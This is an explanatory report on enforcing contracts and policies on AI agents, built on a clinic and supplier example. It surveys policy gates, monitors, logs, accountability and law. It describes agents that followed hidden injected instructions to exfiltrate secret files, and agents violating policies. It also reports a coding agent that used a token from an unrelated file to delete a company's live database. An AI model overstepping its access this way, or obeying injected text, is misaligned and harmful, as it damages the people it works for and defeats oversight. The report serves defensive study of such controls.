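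Agents find long policies harder to follow. In a banking version of the test, they have to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the best published agents succeeded about 25% of the time, and only about 40% when the prompt already contained the documents they needed. Finding the rules is therefore only part of the difficulty. *tau knowledge*, a later page from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, puts the remaining room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37%.

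An agent can also know a rule without having the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on 300 risky runs in which they couldn't see the facts that determined whether an action was allowed. The agents violated the policy in 286 runs when they weren't given it, and in 122 when the prompt included general rules. The clinic's agent would be in this position if it knew about the €3,000 limit but couldn't see what its other copies had spent.

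### What enforcement changes

Palumbo and colleagues reported in the first version of their study that their gate raised compliance from 48% to 93%. This figure needs some care because it counts successful runs, 43 of 90 without the gate and 84 of 90 with it. The runs also came from six customer-service tasks that the team chose because each tends to provoke a particular violation. No violation got through the gate, and the six failed runs involved ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a passenger out of a booking.

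The October revision used all 164 airline and retail tasks, with newer versions of some models. With the gate, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. These smaller gains are a better guide to what a company could expect in everyday use. Success can rise because the gate explains each refusal and the agent tries again. In the earlier tests, for example, agents added checked bags that customers had declined, then removed them after the gate blocked the booking.

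The gate made a larger difference when a document contained hidden instructions to send secret files to an outsider. An agent whose prompt only told it not to leak data sent the files in all five trials. With the gate, it sent none under any of three policies, and it still completed a harmless task every time. Five trials is a small sample, but in a larger test on the AgentDojo benchmark, one of the gate's policies also reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%.

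On AgentDojo, that protection reduced the agents' success on ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%, and a stricter policy reduced it to 33.2%. Staff at a company with rules this strict would probably press it to switch the gate off.

Rules that check only a call's arguments can also block too much. *PolicyGuard* estimates that about two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a booking. ToolGuard, an earlier system, generates code that checks each call without reading the conversation. With ToolGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused correctly in every run, but its four-run success rate on tasks that required action fell from 50% to 19%.

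*PolicyGuard* instead has a second language model read the conversation and tell the agent which step is missing. Overall four-run success rose to 58% for GPT 5.4, 78% for Claude and 60% for Gemini, and all three models handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly in every run. When the developers hid the conversation from a simpler version of the checker, none of the 104 runs that required action succeeded. Some of the gains for individual models could be due to chance, but the pooled results support an overall improvement.

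*AgentSpec* (2025) uses rules with a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, one rule stops it if the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet. Other rules respond by asking the user, carrying out a fixed action or prompting the model to reconsider. In simulated tests, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in some categories without the rules, and none in any of the ten categories with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The developers wrote those rules by hand. When OpenAI's o1 wrote them, the rules caught 87% of the risky cases for a coding agent and 96% for the robot, but only five of eight for a self-driving car.

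*ShieldAgent* (2025) extracts rules from policy documents. Language models then determine the facts of each run, a formal checker tests the rules, and a final calculation weighs the results. ShieldAgent classified 90–92% of runs correctly, compared with 73–76% for GPT-4o with the policy in its prompt.

| System | What makes the decision | Breaches | Useful work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | Datalog rules | Attacks on AgentDojo down from 14.1% to 0.9% | AgentDojo success down from 83.7% to 62.5%, airline success up from 74.7% to 81.5% | Under a millisecond per decision in customer service, where tasks took up to 7% longer |
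| *AgentSpec* | Handwritten rules | No dangerous household task carried out | Safe tasks down from 58.6% to 54.3% | Milliseconds |
| *ShieldAgent* | Language models and a formal checker | 90–92% of runs classified correctly | 4.0–5.6% of safe runs flagged | 31–34 seconds per run |
| *PolicyGuard* | A second language model | All 24 refusal tasks correct in every run | Four-run success up by 6 to 12 points | One model call for each proposed change |

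The table shows that the delay comes mostly from language models, but it can't show which system is best because the systems faced different tasks. *VIGIL* (2026), which checks agents with a logic solver, averages 4.38 seconds per run, and 92.5% of that is spent on one model call that translates the rules. The online check takes 0.27 seconds. Blocked calls also add time, because the agent has to try again. In Palumbo and colleagues' test with secret files, the average run took 5.3 seconds without the gate and between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds with it.

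### Why most alerts can be false

Vague rules often leave no alternative to a language model as judge. Suppose the clinic's judge detects 99% of violations and raises a false alarm on only 1% of permitted actions. The agent performs 10,000 actions, 20 of which are violations:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 19.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Permitted actions | 99.8 | 9,880.2 | 9,980 |

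About 100 of the judge's roughly 120 alerts are false, so a reviewer who opens one at random has roughly a one in six chance of finding a violation. The judge is right about 99% of the time, but permitted actions outnumber violations by 499 to one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

Published false-alarm rates are higher than the 1% in this example. The lowest for *ShieldAgent* is 4.0%, measured on whole runs. If the same rate applied to single actions, the clinic would get about 400 false alerts alongside its 20 violations.

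Fixed rules also raise false alarms when they only approximate what people care about. In the test of *AgentSpec* on a coding agent, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless after inspection. Every instruction in the test was meant to be risky, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary work, where most programs are harmless.

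The clinic can reduce the problem by using exact rules wherever a program can compute the answer and using the judge only for actions that require judgment. If all 20 violations were among 500 outgoing messages, a judge that read only those messages would raise about five false alerts. A second judge could review the alerts, but multiplying the two error rates would overstate its benefit if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

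The harm done by false alerts also depends on what each alert triggers. A reviewer can check a hundred false entries on a list in a few hours, but if each alert blocked an action, a hundred legitimate orders and payments would be stuck until someone released them.

### Events that never reach the log

A missing log entry can make the monitor report a false violation or miss a real one. If the clinic pays but the payment doesn't reach the log, the monitor wrongly reports a violation. If the supplier passes on the order data and nobody records it, the monitor reports no violation and the prohibition stays open.

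Kadaboina addresses part of this with consent records that must include an entry for every action an agent attempts, including those it decides against. Without such an entry, a deliberate refusal looks the same as a system failure. Signatures reveal later changes by outsiders, but two parties acting together could rewrite and re-sign their shared history. Kadaboina therefore suggests storing fingerprints of the records in an outside ledger. This protects existing entries but doesn't help when both parties leave an event out.

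Independent sources are more useful for finding missing entries. The clinic's bank can confirm a payment, and a carrier can confirm a delivery. To detect leaks of order data, the clinic could give each supplier a different contact address. If advertising from a stranger arrived at the address that only the box supplier had, the clinic would have good evidence of a leak, though not proof of who caused it.

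### Harmless actions that are forbidden together

Suppose the supplier's agent has permission to read order data and to post messages on a public marketplace. A gate that checked each call separately would allow both, even if the message contained the clinic's order.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes software that checks an agent over a whole session. The software first combines the rules for all the tools the agent has requested, then either issues a temporary pass or gives a reason for refusing. During the session, it tracks the sensitivity of the material the agent has used and withdraws the pass if the agent moves towards a forbidden combination. The paper demonstrates this in three scenarios but doesn't measure how often the design fails in ordinary work.

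Palumbo and colleagues attach labels to information and pass them along from one event to the next. A message that may depend on the order data gets the label "sensitive", and a rule can forbid sending it outside the company. The labels also follow information from one agent to another, so two agents can't avoid the rule by dividing the work, as long as the gate observes both. But the gate can't determine which information a message actually uses, so it treats each message as if it might depend on everything the agent has read. An agent that had looked at one order could therefore be blocked from sending a harmless holiday greeting.

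### Norms about physical states

Suppose the clinic must keep its vaccine fridge between 2 and 8 °C, and an agent controls the cooling. A gate can refuse a command to set the thermostat to 12 °C, but it can't prevent a power cut or close a door that a nurse has left open.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) explains that blocking a command guarantees only that this command won't run. Whether the temperature stays within its limits depends on a model of the equipment, which may be wrong, and on events outside the model. Refusing a command can do harm if it leaves the equipment without instructions. The gate therefore needs a tested fallback, such as returning the fridge to 5 °C, and a monitor that keeps reading the thermometer after every permitted command.

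Commands that are each safe can also exceed a physical limit together. If the fridge can go 30 minutes without cooling, two agents might each get permission to switch it off for 20 minutes, one right after the other, to save electricity. Ghoroghi argues that the gate needs a rule for dividing such shared margins, since agents would otherwise race to claim them. A ledger like the one for the clinic's monthly budget would work for the fridge, counting minutes instead of euros.

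## Establishing who answers for a breach

The monitor reports that the supplier delivered two days late and that the clinic paid a day late. Neither report explains why this happened or who owes anything for it. A dispute can require four separate findings:

- *Violation:* a party broke a norm that bound it.
- *Causation:* a particular act or omission brought the breach about.
- *Accountability:* a party has to explain the breach to another party, which may judge the explanation.
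- *Liability:* a party must pay compensation or bear some other legal consequence.

People often confuse causing an outcome with being accountable for it, although either can occur without the other. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) gives the example of a bus passenger who doesn't take the empty seat between two strangers. The strangers then meet and later marry. The passenger helped to cause the marriage, but nobody would call the passenger to account for it. A supplier, by contrast, may have to account for a delay that its carrier caused.

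### Both breaches, and a payment to the wrong account

The clinic's log contains dates but no causes. Suppose the carrier's lorry broke down, and the clinic's agent miscalculated the due date and scheduled its payment for day 19.

In a variant, the supplier's invoice contains a wrong account number. The agent sends €864 to that account on day 16, and the bank returns the money on day 18. The supplier corrects the number on day 19, and the agent pays again the same day. If the log records only payments that arrive, the monitor reports the same violation as before.

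| Finding | Late delivery | Late payment | Late payment after wrong bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who violated a norm | The supplier | The clinic | The clinic, as the norm is written |
| What caused it | The carrier's breakdown | The agent's scheduling error | The supplier's invoice |
| Who must explain | The supplier to the clinic, and the carrier to the supplier | The clinic to the supplier, and the agent's operator to the clinic | The clinic for the date, and the supplier for the invoice |
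| Who is liable | The supplier, through the €36 price cut | The clinic, for any interest the law provides | Probably nobody |

The usual first test for causation is whether the breach would have happened without the act. If the invoice had been correct, the money would have arrived on day 16, so the incorrect invoice caused the delay. But the test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the agent should have paid on day 18 but first tried on day 19, and the transfer then failed because of the wrong number on the invoice. Either mistake alone would have made the payment late, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Cranefield and Oren note that responsibility is hardest to determine in group activities, a difficulty known as the "problem of many hands".

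Wang and colleagues point out that the same delay can imply different responsibilities, depending on the terms in force, its causes and the rules on excuses. The clinic's contract has no rule on excuses for late payment. The parties could add that a payment sent on time to the account on the supplier's latest signed invoice counts as on time. The monitor would then report no violation in the variant, if the log includes the first transfer. The invoice must be signed because a fraudster could otherwise send the clinic a false one and leave the supplier unpaid.

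### Four records to keep

To make these findings later, the parties need more than the log's list of dates:

| Record | For the late payment | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version in force | The contract version that both parties confirmed, with its counts-as rules | Whether day 19 was late |
| Credential relied on | The agent's credential and its revocation status at the time | Whether the agent had authority to pay |
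| Event and its source | The bank's confirmation, with the time of the transfer and the time of the log entry | Whether and when the clinic paid |
| Decision record | The invoice the agent read, the due date it calculated and the transfers it attempted | Why the payment was late |

People are most likely to neglect the last of the four records, because nobody needs it while things go well. In the variant, only that record contains the wrong account number. FBT Gibbons' *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* includes how detailed the logs are among the design choices that will determine much of the legal outcome. The law firm's test is whether someone could reconstruct from the logs what the agent saw and why it acted.

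A language model's own explanation is weaker evidence. If someone asks the agent on day 25 why it paid late, it generates a new explanation, which may be plausible but wrong. The clinic should therefore save the inputs and tool calls when the agent acts.

### Signed receipts and tamper-evident logs

A receipt is a statement signed by the party it may later be used against. When the supplier receives the €864, its software can sign a file stating the amount, the date and the order number. The clinic keeps the file, and the supplier can't plausibly deny the payment later. A receipt signed by the clinic itself would prove much less.

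A tamper-evident log links its entries with hashes. If H is the hash function, the hash stored with entry n is

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose the clinic changes the acceptance date from day 13 to day 14 to make its payment look on time. This changes the hash of that entry and every hash after it, but the clinic could recompute them all and present a consistent false log. To prevent this, the parties can send the latest hash each day to an outside ledger like the one Kadaboina suggests. The clinic's new log would then conflict with the hash on file for day 13.

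Suppose a clerk at the storeroom scans the boxes on day 12 but mistakenly enters day 10, and the software signs the entry. The signature is genuine and nobody has altered the record, but the date is wrong. Hashes also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as an employee of the supplier reading the order data to a broker over the phone.

### The August 2026 draft on agent accountability

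Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, propose a way to combine such records for an outsider who trusts neither the agent nor its operator. They separate four questions, each with its own label:

| Label | Question | The clinic's payment |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | Was the agent permitted to act? | Yes, under its credential |
| WHO | Which accountable person authorised this exact action? | Nobody, because the agent acted alone within its limits |
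| WHAT | What did the agent do? | It sent €864 on day 19 |
| AUDIT | Did the controls around the agent work correctly? | The gate's record shows which checks it ran, and in what order |

Different companies can supply the answers, and a verifier can check each one separately. A shared hash of the action can link them. Software can write the same SHA-256 hash as 32 raw bytes, as 64 characters or as those characters after the prefix "sha256:", so the draft requires a program to report a failed match if it can't establish that two hashes use compatible formats. A successful match shows only that two records refer to the same action, not that either record is true.

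The strongest level of assurance requires registering the record with an outside "transparency service". According to Mih and colleagues, registration proves that a signed claim existed at a certain time, but not that the claim is true. It also can't guarantee that the operator registered every action, or that no contradictory record exists elsewhere.

The second question fits the clinic's agent badly, because the clinic uses an agent so that nobody has to approve each order. The person who signed the credential authorised a class of purchases, not this particular payment. Mih and colleagues allow some questions to go unanswered for an action, so an empty WHO field needn't mean anything went wrong. None of the four questions covers what caused a breach or who is liable for it.

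The document is an individual Internet-Draft dated 16 August 2026 that expires on 17 February 2027. It is meant to inform, not to become a standard. The draft expects demand from regulators and notes that the EU AI Act's record-keeping duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, but it doesn't claim that following it would satisfy those duties.

### Giving an account and judging it

Most work on accountability treats software as something that people must account for. Cranefield and Oren instead consider what an agent would need in order to take part in the process itself, in their paper of April 2026. They had to choose among many definitions, since one review they cite found 113 in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations. In theirs, an *accountor* gives an account of its conduct and an *accountee* requests and judges it. The relationship covers a limited area, such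 as this order, and the process has three phases. In the bank-details variant, they could go like this:

1. *Information.* The supplier asks why the money came on day 19. The clinic's agent sends the due date and its list of transfers.
2. *Debate.* The supplier asks about the transfer on day 16. The agent produces the invoice, and the supplier finds the wrong account number.
3. *Judgment.* The supplier accepts the explanation and drops its complaint.

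The clinic can then ask the supplier in turn how the wrong number got onto the invoice. Cranefield and Oren list four possible remedies: correcting the failure, punishing whoever was responsible, paying compensation and preventing a repetition. Preventing a repetition is the most useful here, and the supplier could do it by having its software compare each invoice with its bank records.

Remedies can also cause new failures. In the paper's fictional earthquake scenario, a supply robot meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. Its rules don't let it request a new map until the current one is a day old, and this one is only two hours old. The human operator lowers the limit to an hour and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later, some of the drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor holds the operator to account for not consulting a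 technician.

Cranefield and Oren set out a research agenda and don't report tests of a working system, but their case for the debating phase is convincing because a fixed report of events might have omitted the returned transfer. If the agent that paid existed only for that task, it may no longer be running when the supplier asks, and a new instance can answer only from what the first one saved.

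### Penalties that reach someone who lasts

*Agent Contracts* recognises that deleting a short-lived agent punishes nobody. Otsuka and colleagues add that an agent has no legal personality. A penalty therefore has to fall on a person or organisation that will outlast the agent.

| Sanction | Who bears it | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking a credential | The principal, which loses the agent's services | The principal can issue a new credential at once | Suppliers can refuse every agent of that principal |
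| Reputation | Whoever the rating names | A company can start again under a new name | Others can begin with small orders or ask for payment in advance |
| Deposit | The party that pays it | It ties up money, and someone has to judge each claim | The parties can reserve it for large orders and name a judge beforehand |
| Insurance | The insurer, and the policyholder through its premiums | Insured parties have less reason to be careful | The policyholder can bear the first part of each loss |
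| Contract damages | The party in breach | A lawsuit can cost more than a small claim is worth | The contract can set a fixed sum that the other party deducts |

The clinic's late payment is a good example of the last objection. At an interest rate of 10% a year, one day's delay on €864 costs the supplier

€864 × 0.10 ÷ 365 ≈ €0.24

The supplier won't sue for 24 cents, but it might stop giving credit to a clinic that always pays late. Reputation works well here because the supplier can observe every late payment. The rating should name the clinic rather than the agent's key, because the clinic can replace the key in a minute.

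Leaks of order data need a larger penalty because many go undetected. Suppose a broker offers the supplier €200 for the data and the clinic would discover one leak in ten. A penalty deters a supplier that considers only money if

chance of discovery × penalty > gain

which here means a penalty above €2,000, more than twice the price of the order. A deposit of that size would be impractical for a €900 purchase, so a fixed sum in the contract is probably better. Some legal systems limit penalties that far exceed the likely loss, so a lawyer should check the amount.

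The clinic chose to use the agent and benefits from it, while the supplier had no say in the matter. This is a reason to apply any of these sanctions to the clinic, even though punishing it can seem unfair if it chose a good agent and supervised it sensibly. The clinic can also limit the agent's powers and insure against its mistakes, although the policy may not cover them. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers, courts and regulators among those leaving businesses to pay for answers that their chatbots invented. If the fault lay in the software, the clinic may have a claim against the company that sold it.

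### Whose act it is in law

Otsuka and colleagues reported in April that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, so courts have to apply existing law. The UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, but it is binding only in countries that enact it.

UNCITRAL (2025) attributes an automated system's action in two steps. If the parties agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. The accompanying guide for legislators suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, among other factors. A party can't avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected, or excuse a breach merely by saying that it used an automated system.

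The Model Law attributes an action to a person but leaves that person's liability to other law. For example, it treats the clinic's late payment as the clinic's act but doesn't determine what the clinic owes for it.

Countries can also adopt an optional article on unexpected actions. Under it, the other party can't rely on an action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it. Two mistaken orders show how this could work:

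- The agent orders 9,000 boxes for €90,000. The supplier has read a credential with a limit of €1,000, so it should know that something is wrong. If the clinic could not reasonably have expected the order, the supplier can't hold the clinic to it.
- The agent orders 90 boxes for €900, which takes the month's total to €3,300. The supplier can't see the total and has no reason for suspicion, so the clinic has to pay.

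The clinic's position on the first order would be weaker if its agent had made similar mistakes before, because the clinic might then have expected another. The two parties could agree on clearer rules themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft model terms for such agreements. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the May 2026 draft.

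UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools and leaves agency law unchanged. Lawyers in the United States also ask how agency law, which developed for people who act for others, would apply to software. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes several ways a principal may become bound. *Express* authority could come from the user's command or settings, and *implied* authority from repeatedly letting the agent do a certain kind of task. *Apparent* authority arises when the principal's own conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act. Under *ratification*, a principal that knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If the clinic knows that the agent bought gloves for €1,150 and still keeps and uses them, it will find it hard to deny the purchase.

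### What courts have decided

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled on cryptocurrency trades made by algorithms. Quoine ran the exchange, and an error in its software gave the trader B2C2 a windfall. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were invalid because one side had made a mistake. A majority of the court rejected this argument and found Quoine in breach of contract.

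In such a case, the legal test is whether the other side knew of the mistake. Because an algorithm can't know anything, the court looked at what the programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the question was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the algorithm's offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period ran from the programming until the contract was formed. A supplier whose programmer designed its software to profit from misplaced decimal points could therefore lose the resulting contracts.

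Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the judgment dealt with *deterministic* algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. A language-model agent can negotiate terms that its developer never considered, so the developer's knowledge is less informative about a particular offer. A court could look instead at the instructions the clinic gave. UNCITRAL considered a rule on the state of mind behind automated actions but left the matter to judges.

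In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages, because its chatbot had misinformed him about reduced fares. He had asked about them after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

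The passenger won because the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its statements, so the decision doesn't establish that a chatbot can change a contract. It also came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts needn't follow it. The decision would still discourage a clinic from arguing that its agent alone is to blame.

In a more recent American case, a district court barred the AI company Perplexity in March 2026 from using its shopping agent on Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) took the ruling to suggest that a user's consent alone might not make the agent's access lawful. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) lifted the ban on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the appeals court, on the facts before it, treated the user and not the AI tool as the one who "accesses" the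 site under a federal computer-crime law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place in September.

The decision is consistent with treating an agent as its user's tool, but it interprets a statute on computer access and doesn't settle whether a principal must honour a purchase that exceeds the agent's limits. No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled that. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) also found no clear legal answer, as of August, for agents that break into other companies' systems.

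*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that went far beyond its task in April at PocketOS, a small software company. After running into a login problem, the agent found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume containing the company's live database. The token let it delete the volume, but nobody had asked it to. Brinsa also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. His position suggests how a regulator may approach such cases, but it doesn't bind the courts.

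### What a machine verdict counts for in court

Suppose the supplier takes the clinic to court with a printout that says "payment norm violated on day 19". The printout is the result of a calculation, and the judge still has to decide whether its inputs were right. The clinic could challenge it on several grounds:

- *The text.* The rule in the program might not match the contract.
- *The facts.* The log might contain a wrong date or omit the returned transfer.
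- *The interpretation.* If the agent sent the acceptance message without the power to accept, the payment was on time under the rule about silence discussed earlier.
- *The law.* A court might excuse a delay that the supplier's own invoice caused, even if the program has no rule for excuses.

Under the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid merely because its terms are in computer code, but according to UNCITRAL's guide, the ordinary rules of evidence and interpretation still apply. The optional article on unexpected actions doesn't settle who must prove what.

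*Moffatt* shows how a tribunal may treat simple digital evidence. The passenger had to show that his version was more likely than not to be true, and a screenshot of the chatbot's answer helped him do so. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't submit them, so that defence failed. The airline also offered no evidence of the reduced fare, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal inferred that such evidence wouldn't have helped it. A company that submits only the monitor's verdict, without the contract and the log, risks the same result.

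The supplier should therefore submit the rules, the log entries with their sources and the exact version of the program, so that the clinic's expert can rerun the calculation. If both sides get the same result, they can limit the argument to the inputs and the law. A language model's verdict is harder to check this way, because a second run may give a different answer.

The parties can also agree in advance that the monitor's result stands unless one of them objects within, say, 14 days. That would settle most small disputes cheaply. Courts may not always enforce such a clause. The clinic should insist on an exception for errors in the log, since the supplier might control some of the entries.
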